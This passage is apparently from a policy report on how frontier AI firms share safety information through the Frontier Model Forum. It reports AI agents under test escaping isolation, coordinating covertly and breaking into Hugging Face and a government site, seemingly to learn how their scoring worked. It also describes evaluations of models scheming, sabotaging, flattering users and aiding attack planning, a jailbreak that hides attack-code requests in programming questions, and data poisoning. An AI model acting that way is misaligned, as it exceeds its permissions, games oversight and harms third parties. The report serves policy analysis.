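The first firm could share only the test result and leave out the training method. This protects some of its trade secrets, but in the example the result alone might be enough to change the rival's mind. The firm could also wait until it has released the model. By then its rivals could test the model themselves, so the warning would reveal little, but it would come too late to give them a head start. An earlier warning may not keep them ahead for long anyway, since developers announce most of their successes when they release a product.

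Ten days before the agreement, the Forum published an issue brief on which biosafety test results to release to the public, which to show only to trusted experts, and which to keep private. The annual report describes the brief as preliminary thinking across the member firms. The brief suggests that the firms expected to withhold some results even from trusted outsiders.

In the earlier example of six firms, the harm to each firm from sharing was equivalent to 5 unfixed flaws. Sharing information about a capability of concern could easily do a firm much more harm, because the firm gives away a commercial lead. Members are therefore likely to share jailbreaks more readily than information about dangerous capabilities, even though warnings about those capabilities may matter more to the public.

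### Terms that only the members know

The Forum has not published the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page repeats the three categories and links to the announcement, a later progress update and an issue brief. These leave out most of what an outsider would need to judge how binding the arrangement is:

- Does a member ever have to contribute anything?
- How soon after a discovery should it warn the others?
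- What happens to a firm that leaks a rival's information or uses it to win customers?
- If a firm leaves, must it delete what it has received?

The Forum refers to "voluntary inter-firm information-sharing" and has mentioned no quotas or deadlines. This probably means that firms decide each time whether to share, though it could mean that they were free to sign but must now contribute. If they decide each time, a firm could sign, receive everything its rivals sent and contribute nothing without breaking the agreement.

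The jailbreaks need to stay secret, but the rules for exchanging them could be public. The FAA published the regulation that protects flight data, along with a model plan for airlines, and the Biomarkers Consortium published its rules on patents and data. The AI firms may fear that a published deadline would help someone sue a member that missed it. Because the terms aren't public, outsiders can't check whether members are keeping to them.

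### Other channels and a broader proposal

Other channels covered some of what the Forum left out. The AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Partnership on AI set up, is open to the public and had more than 2,000 reports by early 2024. It records harms from systems in use, but not vulnerabilities or near misses. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers to report to the government on their most powerful models, including the results of safety tests. The requirement applied initially to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, two months before the Forum announced its agreement.

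The Forum's mandate included governments, but the agreement was for members only. A developer could still brief officials on its own. The Forum describes such briefings as voluntary and often informal, with both sides agreeing on what would be useful to share.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed a more ambitious design, in which developers would report to governments, to one another and to independent experts. Three of the paper's ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, part of one of the Forum's founding members, so some people in the industry were already familiar with the idea.

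| Information | Recipients under the 2024 proposal | Place in the 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods and upcoming models | Governments only | No category |
| Dangerous capabilities | Governments, participating developers and independent experts | Capabilities of concern, for member firms only |
| Incidents and near misses | Governments, participating developers and independent experts | No category of their own |
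| Safeguards and company risk management | Governments, participating developers and independent experts | No category of their own |

Under this division, rivals learn about the danger and only governments learn how the developer built the model, which is one answer to the problem of revealing what is achievable. Kolt and colleagues admit that the boundary is hard to draw. For instance, a technique for making a model follow instructions both reduces risk and improves the product.

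They also propose that only developers who contribute information should receive any. In the six-firm example, a firm whose five rivals all share would then come out 15 ahead by sharing and get nothing by staying silent, whereas without the rule silence would have left it 20 ahead. A firm still loses by sharing if no rival shares, or if only one does (4 minus 5 leaves it 1 behind), but it gains once two rivals share. The firms' problem is then to get the first few to start together, which is easier than persuading each of them to act against its own interest.

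To help get sharing started, the proposal suggests that firms could pay a deposit and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. If each instalment were worth more to a firm than the trouble of sharing, the firm would share regardless of what its rivals did. However, someone would have to judge good faith, and a firm could try to satisfy the rule by sharing only its least interesting flaws.

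Kolt and colleagues recognise that developers might submit false or incomplete reports. If participation is voluntary, their proposal relies mainly on firms' commitments and deposits. Under regulation, it would add penalties for misreporting, independent auditors to help detect it, and legal protection for firms that report honestly. They also warn that a duty to disclose test results could discourage some developers from testing their models rigorously.

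## AI, March 2025 to June 2026: the agreement in use

The 2025 agreement remains secret, but in its May 2026 brief the Frontier Model Forum listed nine permitted uses for shared information, all concerning safety or security. It is less clear how anyone would find out if a member used the information for other purposes.

### What recipients may do

The nine uses fall roughly into four groups.

| Aim | Permitted uses |
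|---|---|
| Catching attackers | Detecting threats and profiling the people behind them; monitoring for misuse and unauthorised access; preparing incident response plans |
| Fixing weaknesses | Improving safeguards; finding and repairing flaws in the firm's own systems; developing models more safely |
| Testing and research | Running safety and security evaluations; doing AI safety research |
| Internal rules | Writing policies and compliance procedures for AI safety and security |

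For six of the nine items on the list, the Forum adds a limit such as "solely for safety and security purposes". Its description of safety research is looser and includes enabling independent evaluations of models' capabilities as well as their safety. Nothing on the list covers marketing or making a product more useful, so the agreement presumably forbids both.

This line can be hard to draw. Suppose a firm sends a rival 400 jailbreaks that hide requests for attack code inside ordinary programming questions. The rival uses them to generate 8,000 similar prompts and trains its model to refuse them. The Forum's list clearly allows this, since it includes generating synthetic data to close known safety gaps. To keep the model from becoming too cautious, the rival also trains it to answer 8,000 harmless questions that resemble the jailbreaks. The share of jailbreaks that succeed falls from 30%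 to 4%. The model also wrongly refuses only 5% of legitimate security questions, down from 12%, an improvement that programmers would pay for.

The rival has probably kept to the rules, because they restrict the purpose for which shared information is used, not the side effects of using it. Mentioning the jailbreaks in a sales pitch would break the rules. If the rival later expands the set of harmless questions mainly because customers like the results, its purpose has changed, even though its engineers are doing almost the same work.

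The first firm can't see any of this, and testing the finished model won't reveal why the rival chose its training data. In aviation, a pilot whom the FAA punished using protected flight data would at least know about the penalty, whereas a firm whose jailbreaks helped improve a rival's product might never find out. The Forum has not said whether the agreement gives members any right to inspect how other members use shared information.

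Limits on how firms use shared information are weakest for capabilities of concern. In the earlier example, a firm learned from a warning that a $200 million training method worked. It could promise to use the warning only for safety, but its managers couldn't forget it when they next discussed the budget. The firm could instead keep the warning within its safety team. The Forum says the exchange brings together the teams working directly on technical solutions, which may limit how widely such warnings spread within a firm.

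### The first year's results

In its February 2026 progress update, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had shared information under the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said they had also used the agreement to develop guidance and evaluation datasets for "dual-use" prompts (those that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose) in biology and cybersecurity.

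A question about how a virus spreads through the air might come from a student or from someone who wants to cause an outbreak, and the model usually can't distinguish between them. Guidance can suggest how much detail the model should give, and a common dataset lets the firms check how their models respond to the same questions. The guidance and dataset may be among the agreement's more useful products, because a firm that refuses such questions while its rivals answer them loses customers without making the information much harder to get.

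The Forum says in its update that members shared "the covered information", which would include capabilities of concern. But none of its examples is a warning that a model had gained a dangerous ability. That fits the expectation that firms would share jailbreaks more readily than commercially sensitive news about capabilities, though the examples are too few to confirm it.

In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum called the first year "promising" and said the shared information had led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it described none of them. The Forum has published no count of the warnings members sent, no figures for how quickly they responded and no outside assessment. In September 2026, its publications page listed no newer update on sharing.

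The Forum could publish such figures without revealing whose models were weak. It could report, for example, that members had shared 60 jailbreaks in a year, that 25 of them worked on at least one other member's model, and that the median repair took nine days. Outsiders could then tell whether members were sharing a lot or almost nothing, which the Forum's statements don't show.

Later in 2026 the Forum drafted a scale that would make such figures more meaningful. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes a system for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It gives each jailbreak a score from 0 to 3 on each of four measures:

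- how much it adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how easy it is to use;
- how easy it is to discover.

The first measure matters most. A jailbreak that helps someone overload a website would score low on it, because criminals already sell that service cheaply. A firm that received five warnings in a week could use a common scale to tell which to deal with first. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the draft before then.

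### Accusations of copying

The exchange with the most public detail concerns distillation, in which a "student" model is trained on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is adversarial when someone does it to another firm's model at scale and against that firm's terms of service.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief published on 23 February, explains the main methods. A distiller may ask the teacher to write out its chain of thought, the reasoning that leads to an answer. Developers usually hide the full version from users because it shows how the model solves problems. The distiller collects thousands of questions with their reasoning and answers, then trains the student to produce similar reasoning and answers. The distiller can also ask the teacher to grade answers and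 explain its grades, which reveals the criteria it uses.

The Forum concedes that all these methods also have innocent uses, which makes adversarial distillation hard to detect. For example, a teacher might ask for worked solutions to maths problems, and a company might use one model to grade another.

The Forum's brief names no culprits. On the same day, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude.

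| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence Anthropic cited for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, and avoiding censored topics | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using tools and computers, and interpreting images | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and using tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

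DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for only about 1% of these exchanges, and MiniMax for nearly four-fifths. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and when Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

The total averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a simple limit on each account would catch many honest customers. Anthropic says it looked instead for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of nearly identical prompts. The distillers reached Claude through commercial services that resell access. One of these services ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of other customers.

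These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, and it published a description of its evidence but not the underlying records. It says that in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. That would strengthen the accusation, but Anthropic doesn't name the partners or say which cases they confirmed.

### What Bloomberg reported in April

By February 2026, Anthropic was sending technical indicators of distillation to other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities, though it didn't mention the Forum. On 6 April, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing such information through the Forum. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) attributes this to "people familiar with the matter".

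In the full report, republished by Hindustan Times as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, OpenAI is the only named source for the exchange and confirmed that it was taking part through the Forum. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Unnamed people said the exchange was limited because the firms didn't know how much antitrust law allowed them to share. The claim that distillation costs US developers billions of dollars a year in profit comes from one anonymous person describing estimates by US officials.

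Two days later, *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD, went further than Bloomberg's report. It said the three firms had "announced plans" to share information and would report publicly on Chinese efforts to steal from them. Bloomberg had reported neither an announcement nor a plan to publish. OpenAI's confirmation and Anthropic's February post make it fairly certain that some exchange exists, but they don't show how large it is or whether it has stopped anyone.

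Pooling information could plausibly help. Suppose a reseller runs 300 accounts with each of three developers, and at first no developer sees enough to be suspicious. Then one developer traces 40 of its accounts to the same few internet addresses and sends those addresses to the other two, which find them in their own logs and uncover the rest of the network.

The firms also have more reason to share here than in the earlier example of six firms, where a firm gained nothing by helping its rivals fix their flaws. If a distiller fails to copy OpenAI's model, it becomes a weaker competitor to Anthropic too. Sharing is also less risky, because a list of suspicious addresses reveals little about how the sender's model works. If sending the list harms a firm as much as 1 unfixed flaw would, and setting back a common competitor helps it as much as fixing 3 flaws would, the firm should send the list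 even if nobody sends anything back.

### Safety or business?

Bloomberg's report doesn't say whether the three firms were sharing under the 2025 agreement or through a separate arrangement. The agreement's "threats" category covers unauthorised access, which could include fraudulent accounts. But recipients may profile the people behind a threat only for safety and security purposes. If the information falls under the agreement, the firms need a safety reason for blocking a distiller, and lost sales alone would not be enough.

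They do offer safety reasons. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, gave two in written testimony to a congressional subcommittee on 4 June 2026. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) argues that distillation passes on a model's abilities but not its safeguards. Foreign rivals can therefore advance faster, and hackers linked to their governments can use the resulting models against the United States. If the rivals release their models openly, criminals can also use them without safeguards. Anthropic adds that distillation weakens US export controls on advanced chips, because it gives Chinese developers abilities that they would otherwise need more chips to develop.

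The evidence for these arguments is incomplete. Meserole notes that people have used DeepSeek's models in cyberattacks, but this doesn't show that the models learned the relevant skills through distillation. A distiller can also add safeguards of its own. According to the Hindustan Times, the three US firms had not shown as of April how much of China's progress depended on distillation. If little of it did, blocking distillers would do little for safety.

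The commercial motive is easier to see. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* describes the exchange as a defence of the firms' "commercial edge" against cheaper Chinese models, and says Pinterest and Airbnb have tried such models. US developers have spent heavily on the assumption that customers will pay for access to their models. A competitor that can train on those models' outputs avoids part of that cost and can charge less.

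Both motives are probably real, but the exchange fits the commercial one more closely. A distiller that reproduced every safeguard would still violate the terms of service. A developer that built a model from scratch and released it without safeguards would not be a target, even though that model could do as much harm as a distilled one. However, the three firms can block a distiller's accounts, and they have no comparable way to stop the other developer.

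### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. This was more direct than relying on a rival's warnings, which contain only what the rival knows and is willing to admit. Neither company's account mentions the Forum. The companies exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August, to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings.

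*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and compared them with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already public. The companies used the same access as outside programmers, but each relaxed some of its external safety filters so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

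Anthropic's most labour-intensive test used an AI agent built on Claude. The agent invented a situation, played the user and kept up a long conversation with the model being tested, for example while posing as someone planning an attack. Another copy of Claude scored the transcript, usually without being told which model it came from, and researchers reviewed some of the results. The scores for misuse came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns. OpenAI (2025) mostly reused tests it had written for its own models, such as hiding a password in a model's instructions and trying to trick the model into revealing it.

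| Behaviour | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Helping with harmful requests | Anthropic | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped; o3 and Sonnet 4 were more cautious |
| Flattering users or agreeing with them too readily | Anthropic | A problem to some degree in every model except o3 |
| Carrying out hidden sabotage | Anthropic | Claude models succeeded more often, mostly because they coped better with the test's tools |
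| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly |
| Resisting jailbreaks | OpenAI | Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini |
| Answering factual questions without making things up | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but invented more |
| Scheming | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |

The most worrying results involved misuse. In Anthropic's simulations, models gave detailed help with making bombs and planning terrorist attacks. The agent usually only had to ask, though it sometimes needed a flimsy excuse or several attempts. Opus 4 also did some of this, but it resisted more.

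Both companies warned against treating the exercise as a precise ranking. Anthropic had designed its tools for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with them in about 6% of transcripts. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, the Claude models did about as well as o3 once researchers allowed for errors by the automatic grader. The companies had also relaxed some filters, so the results may not apply to the products most people use.

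Even so, direct testing revealed things that a voluntary warning might not have. To warn its rivals that GPT-4.1 would help plan an attack, OpenAI would have had to discover the problem, consider it serious and be willing to disclose it. Anthropic needed only access and OpenAI's permission to test the model. OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its own research priorities, so it probably already knew about some of them. But it said that tests of less conventional behaviour, such as whistleblowing by a model, went beyond those priorities.

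Testing can also expose a firm that is withholding information. If a member reported no jailbreaks all year and a rival found ten in that member's model within a week, the others would have reason to doubt its reports. But Anthropic couldn't have learned from these tests that someone had tried to steal OpenAI's model weights or that an unreleased model had a dangerous ability, and it couldn't read the OpenAI models' private reasoning. It would still depend on OpenAI for that information.

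Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much organising. If each of the six Forum members tested the other five, they would need 30 separate sets of tests. Bowman and colleagues suggested that developers publish their tests so that anyone could run them. This would take less organising, but a developer could then train its model to pass the tests.

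### Plans to admit others

In its February 2026 progress update, the Frontier Model Forum announced that it would try voluntary information sharing with non-members, beginning with other frontier developers, and set up channels with governments "as needed". In May, it was still "working to expand" the exchange to other developers and exploring what it could appropriately share with governments.

There is no public sign that either plan has gone further. In his June testimony, Meserole lists the same six members and mentions no outside participants in the agreement. The Forum's publications page for September contains no announcement of any. The Forum could be running a private trial, but if so, other developers can't easily tell whether they are eligible or what they would have to promise.

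The dispute over distillation makes it harder to include some of the developers who might benefit from information sharing. A model trained on Claude's answers may have some of Claude's weaknesses, so a jailbreak that works on Claude might work on that model too. But Anthropic would probably not send jailbreaks for Claude to companies it had just accused of copying it.

### The case for existing channels

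When Meserole testified in June, he urged Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones, arguing that this would be faster and more effective than starting from scratch. Several developers already brief the US government voluntarily, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. Other existing channels include the Forum's own agreement and the ISACs.

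He also asked the government to clarify what firms may share under antitrust and export-control law, and added in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Firms also needed to know when the public might gain access to sensitive information they had given to agencies. Finally, he wanted the channels to carry fewer, more useful warnings.

Part of Meserole's testimony weakens his case. He told the subcommittee that AI's growing skill at hacking had followed a long-standing trend and shouldn't have surprised anyone, but that awareness of the trend among policymakers had been "relatively low". The developers had known about it, and several already had private channels to the government. If officials were still surprised, those channels had not informed enough of the right people. Meserole proposes strengthening the channels, which may well be quicker than replacing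 them and would leave the industry-run Forum at the centre of sharing between developers.

Others wanted a new body for sharing information. President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan had called for an ISAC for AI, partly to deal with distillation, according to the Hindustan Times. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for a centre where companies and the government would pool what they know about threats. On 12 June, eight days after Meserole testified, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and its safeguarded version, Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the decision, saying the jailbreak that prompted it was narrow, and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement. Hersman blames the confusion partly on the lack of standard procedures and an agreed set of facts. She also points out that much of what the government knows about hostile groups is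 highly classified, so developers can't learn it from one another.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all founders of the Forum, later began planning a new safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They had decided that existing institutions weren't enough, at least for setting standards.

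## AI, July to December 2026: agent incidents and plans for new bodies

In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum warned that the rules for exchanging information about AI risks would be hard to revise under the pressure of a major incident. Two months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Anthropic then disclosed break-ins by its own models, and an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website. These incidents tested whether developers could warn one another in time, and added to the pressure for new safety bodies and for laws requiring developers to report.

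### Break-ins by agents under test

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

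Anthropic's incidents also happened during testing. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company blamed misconfigured tests going back to April. The other dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and from Fortune's coverage of it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the Hugging Face attack began |
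|---|---|---|
| 11 July | OpenAI's agents begin the attack, which lasts until 13 July | 0 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible | 9 |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its models' break-ins at three organisations | 19 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish reports on the Hugging Face attack | 46 |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to its own agents, and another 37 to publish a full account. Anthropic's disclosure came between 91 and 120 days after the earliest of its faulty tests, depending on when in April that test took place. Anthropic's interval is much longer, but how much of it the company could have used to warn others depends on when it discovered the problem.

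In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent got into a government health website with a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate, according to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an article by the Australian law firm Piper Alderman. The complaint concerned disclosure to the victim, not to OpenAI's rivals.

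### What an earlier warning could have changed

When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, other developers could learn that someone had broken in, but not that a rival's test agents had done it. OpenAI could have told them this from 20 July. That alone would have been a good reason to check their own tests, though they would have needed more detail to know what to look for.

Anthropic might also have helped OpenAI if it had noticed one of its break-ins in May and told the other Forum members. OpenAI would then have had several weeks to examine its own tests before 11 July. It's hard to know whether this would have prevented the attack. Anthropic blamed the way it had set up its tests, but much of OpenAI's problem was that agents worked together when they weren't supposed to. An engineer checking for the first fault could easily have missed the second.

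A warning would be most useful when two developers use the same outside tester. Suppose a testing company runs 200 hacking tests a week for each of two developers, and both sets of tests have the same faulty connection to the internet. The first developer discovers the fault and stops its tests. If the second has to wait 37 days for a full public report, the company will run about 1,060 more tests for it, any of which could reach a real target. A private message on the first day would prevent nearly all of those tests.

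In that situation the tester may be a better channel than the Forum, because the tester knows which of its clients have the same fault and can repair it for all of them at once. But its contract with the first developer might forbid it from telling the second what happened. Developers could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance that a tester may pass on safety warnings without naming the client.

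It isn't clear how well such a warning would fit the 2025 agreement. An agent's ability to break into computer systems without human direction falls under capabilities of concern. A badly configured test is harder to place, because the agreement's first category covers flaws in models, and this flaw is in the equipment around the model. Once a firm had sent the warning, though, the others could use it for safety testing and preparing incident response plans, which are among the permitted uses.

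### Whether the Forum's channel carried warnings

The Frontier Model Forum's publications don't show whether its members warned one another. On 3 June, 38 days before the attack, the Forum published an issue brief on security practices for AI agents, so it was already working on the general problem. By 10 September it had published none on the July incidents. Its most recent brief, from 31 July, was about AI agents and biological tools.

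Members may still have used the channel. The exchange is confidential, so the public might not have known if OpenAI had sent all five other members a detailed warning on 20 July. Firms also have good reasons to keep quiet about an incident while governments are investigating it. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI developers, called the details of how members implement and use the agreement "unclear". The Forum could at least say whether members had received a warning about a publicly known attack, and how soon.

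Even if the Forum's six members had shared information perfectly, they would have left out the victims, Hugging Face and the Australian government, because neither was a member. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers. Victims need the developer to contact them directly, whether voluntarily or because a law requires it.

### Plans for a Standards Authority

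In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. He expected the industry to provide most of its funding, because large-scale tests need expensive computing and highly skilled staff. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three had started talking before 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing.

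Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted a standards body with federal oversight, but a draft White House order to create it failed to win enough support within the administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they instead planned a body of their own, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

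A fuller account of the same plan appears in a Chinese business publication, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It says the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new rules, and that the White House then told the three firms to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further. Under the plan, the Authority would:

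- support tests by outsiders before a developer deploys a model;
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- accredit auditors and auditing firms;
- clarify what developers must do to keep the voluntary safety promises they have already made.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should run tests itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this, but some members doubted that it had the resources for all the testing that advanced models will need.

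The rules on incidents matter most for information sharing. The Authority could set a common definition of an incident and a deadline for reporting it, whereas the Forum has published no deadlines. Members would then know what to expect from one another, and an auditor could check whether a firm had complied. However, the plan doesn't yet specify who would receive the reports. If they went only to the Authority, other firms might learn no more about incidents than they do now.

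The three firms based their plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which US brokers fund and which writes and enforces rules for them. The resemblance is limited. US law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels therefore loses much of its business. An AI developer that disliked a ruling by the new Authority could presumably leave and keep selling its models. As Stan notes, the firms have not said what enforcement powers the Authority would have.

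Its independence would depend partly on whom it hires. According to 李, the working group discussed former officials from both the Trump and Biden administrations for senior posts. It also considered two scientific advisers: Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well, but Christiano would help set rules for a company he has close ties to. The group had not yet approached some of the people on its list.

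The Authority would overlap with the Forum, which also works on safety standards. It would differ mainly in being able to enforce its standards and take a direct part in evaluating models. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another body would solve much, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new institution.

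By early December, there was no clear public sign that the Authority had launched. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, which deals with very advanced AI, told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Developers will probably have to choose their auditors before the Authority can accredit any.

### The "cartel" objection

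Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant US developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post on 13 September, he agreed that AI needs guardrails. What he disputed was which companies should have a say in drafting them, and for whose benefit.

Safety rules can favour large companies even when nobody intends them to. Suppose the Authority required a yearly audit that cost $5 million. A developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on the audit, while one with $50 million would spend 10%. If customers came to expect the audit certificate, the smaller firm would lose business unless it paid to meet requirements set by a body run by its competitors.

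None of the three firms seems to have answered Gomez directly. The day after his post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, again called for common industry standards and described monopoly as one of the two worst outcomes for AI, alongside loss of control, so he at least claims to share Gomez's concern. The plan also partly addresses that concern, because Meta and many developers of open-source models are not expected to face evaluation in the first round, although they could later if their models became capable enough. But the Authority would set that threshold, and the firms had not settled who could join the Authority. A company could therefore avoid the first evaluations and still have no say in the rules that later applied to it.

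The objection is stronger against some of the Authority's functions than others. Power over certificates or releases could keep a competitor out of the market. A duty to report break-ins would be much harder to use that way, and smaller developers would benefit if they could read the reports. Some critics worry instead that such a body would be too weak. Bill Gates seems to share this worry, since he said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

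### The AI-ISAC since July 2025

The US government had already proposed a different kind of body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), in President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, with help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the White House's cyber office.

The planned AI information-sharing centre has made little visible progress. On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the government's cybersecurity agency, called its status an "ongoing policy dialogue" and said he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported that he told the same audience the administration wanted to "get that relationship right" with the industry. By December, 17 months after the plan, there was no clear public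 sign that the centre had opened.

A private group has the same name as the body the government promised, but the two are separate. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced the private group's launch in October 2025.

Even if the government opens its AI-ISAC, it may not help the developers much. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that, under the Action Plan, it is meant for power companies, hospitals and other critical infrastructure that uses AI. They want it to include the companies that build the models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), the operators of large data centres, and government bodies such as the FBI and the National Security Agency.

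In their design, companies would report incidents, new attack methods and early signs of coordinated campaigns to the government. The government would tell companies which foreign groups were behind an attack, describe software flaws not yet publicly known, and send alerts during an operation.

Banerjee and Aarne are especially concerned about data poisoning. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents, few enough for a developer to overlook, planted a hidden behaviour in models of different sizes. Existing legal protection for sharing information about cyber threats may not cover warnings about data poisoning, so they want the government to protect such warnings explicitly. They criticise the Forum's agreement for lacking this protection and for leaving the government out.

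For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank ways of making AI more secure. Sharing information and incidents came second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues argue that speed matters more in AI than in other industries because a weakness found today may be irrelevant within months. They see the Forum as a partial solution with too few participants, too little depth on security and not enough structured, day-to-day exchange.

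Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. The paper acknowledges that several of its recommendations, especially those on testing and auditing, could bring Irregular more business. It doesn't include the recommendation to create an AI-ISAC among these, so the conflict of interest probably matters less for that recommendation.

To discourage free riding, they also propose that members pay fees and meet expectations about what they contribute, and that some benefits could depend on whether members report incidents. This resembles the earlier proposal by Kolt and colleagues that only developers who contribute information should receive any. Such a condition would be difficult to apply to government agencies, which may have to withhold secret intelligence even when they have received a lot of information from the companies.

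Including the government could make companies more cautious. A developer might describe a break-in frankly to five rivals but hesitate if the FBI were listening. The FAA eased the same worry among US airlines and pilots by setting rules on how it could use their information. In July 2026 the Department of Homeland Security seemed to move the other way. It revived a general council for sharing information about threats to critical infrastructure, but without the liability protection its predecessor had offered, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. An AI-ISAC without that protection would give developers little reason to be candid.

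### Laws that require reports

While these plans were being discussed, some states had already made reporting compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Tam explains in *United States* that it requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which also covers incident reports, takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

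How much the public learns from these laws depends on how officials apply them. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in applying its law will influence AI governance in other states and abroad. If California defined a critical incident narrowly, for example, other states might copy the definition, and events such as the July break-ins could fall outside all of their laws.

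Congress has not passed an equivalent law. Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | How it would check models | Other main features |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations verify them | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations verify them | A developer needs approval before it releases a model |
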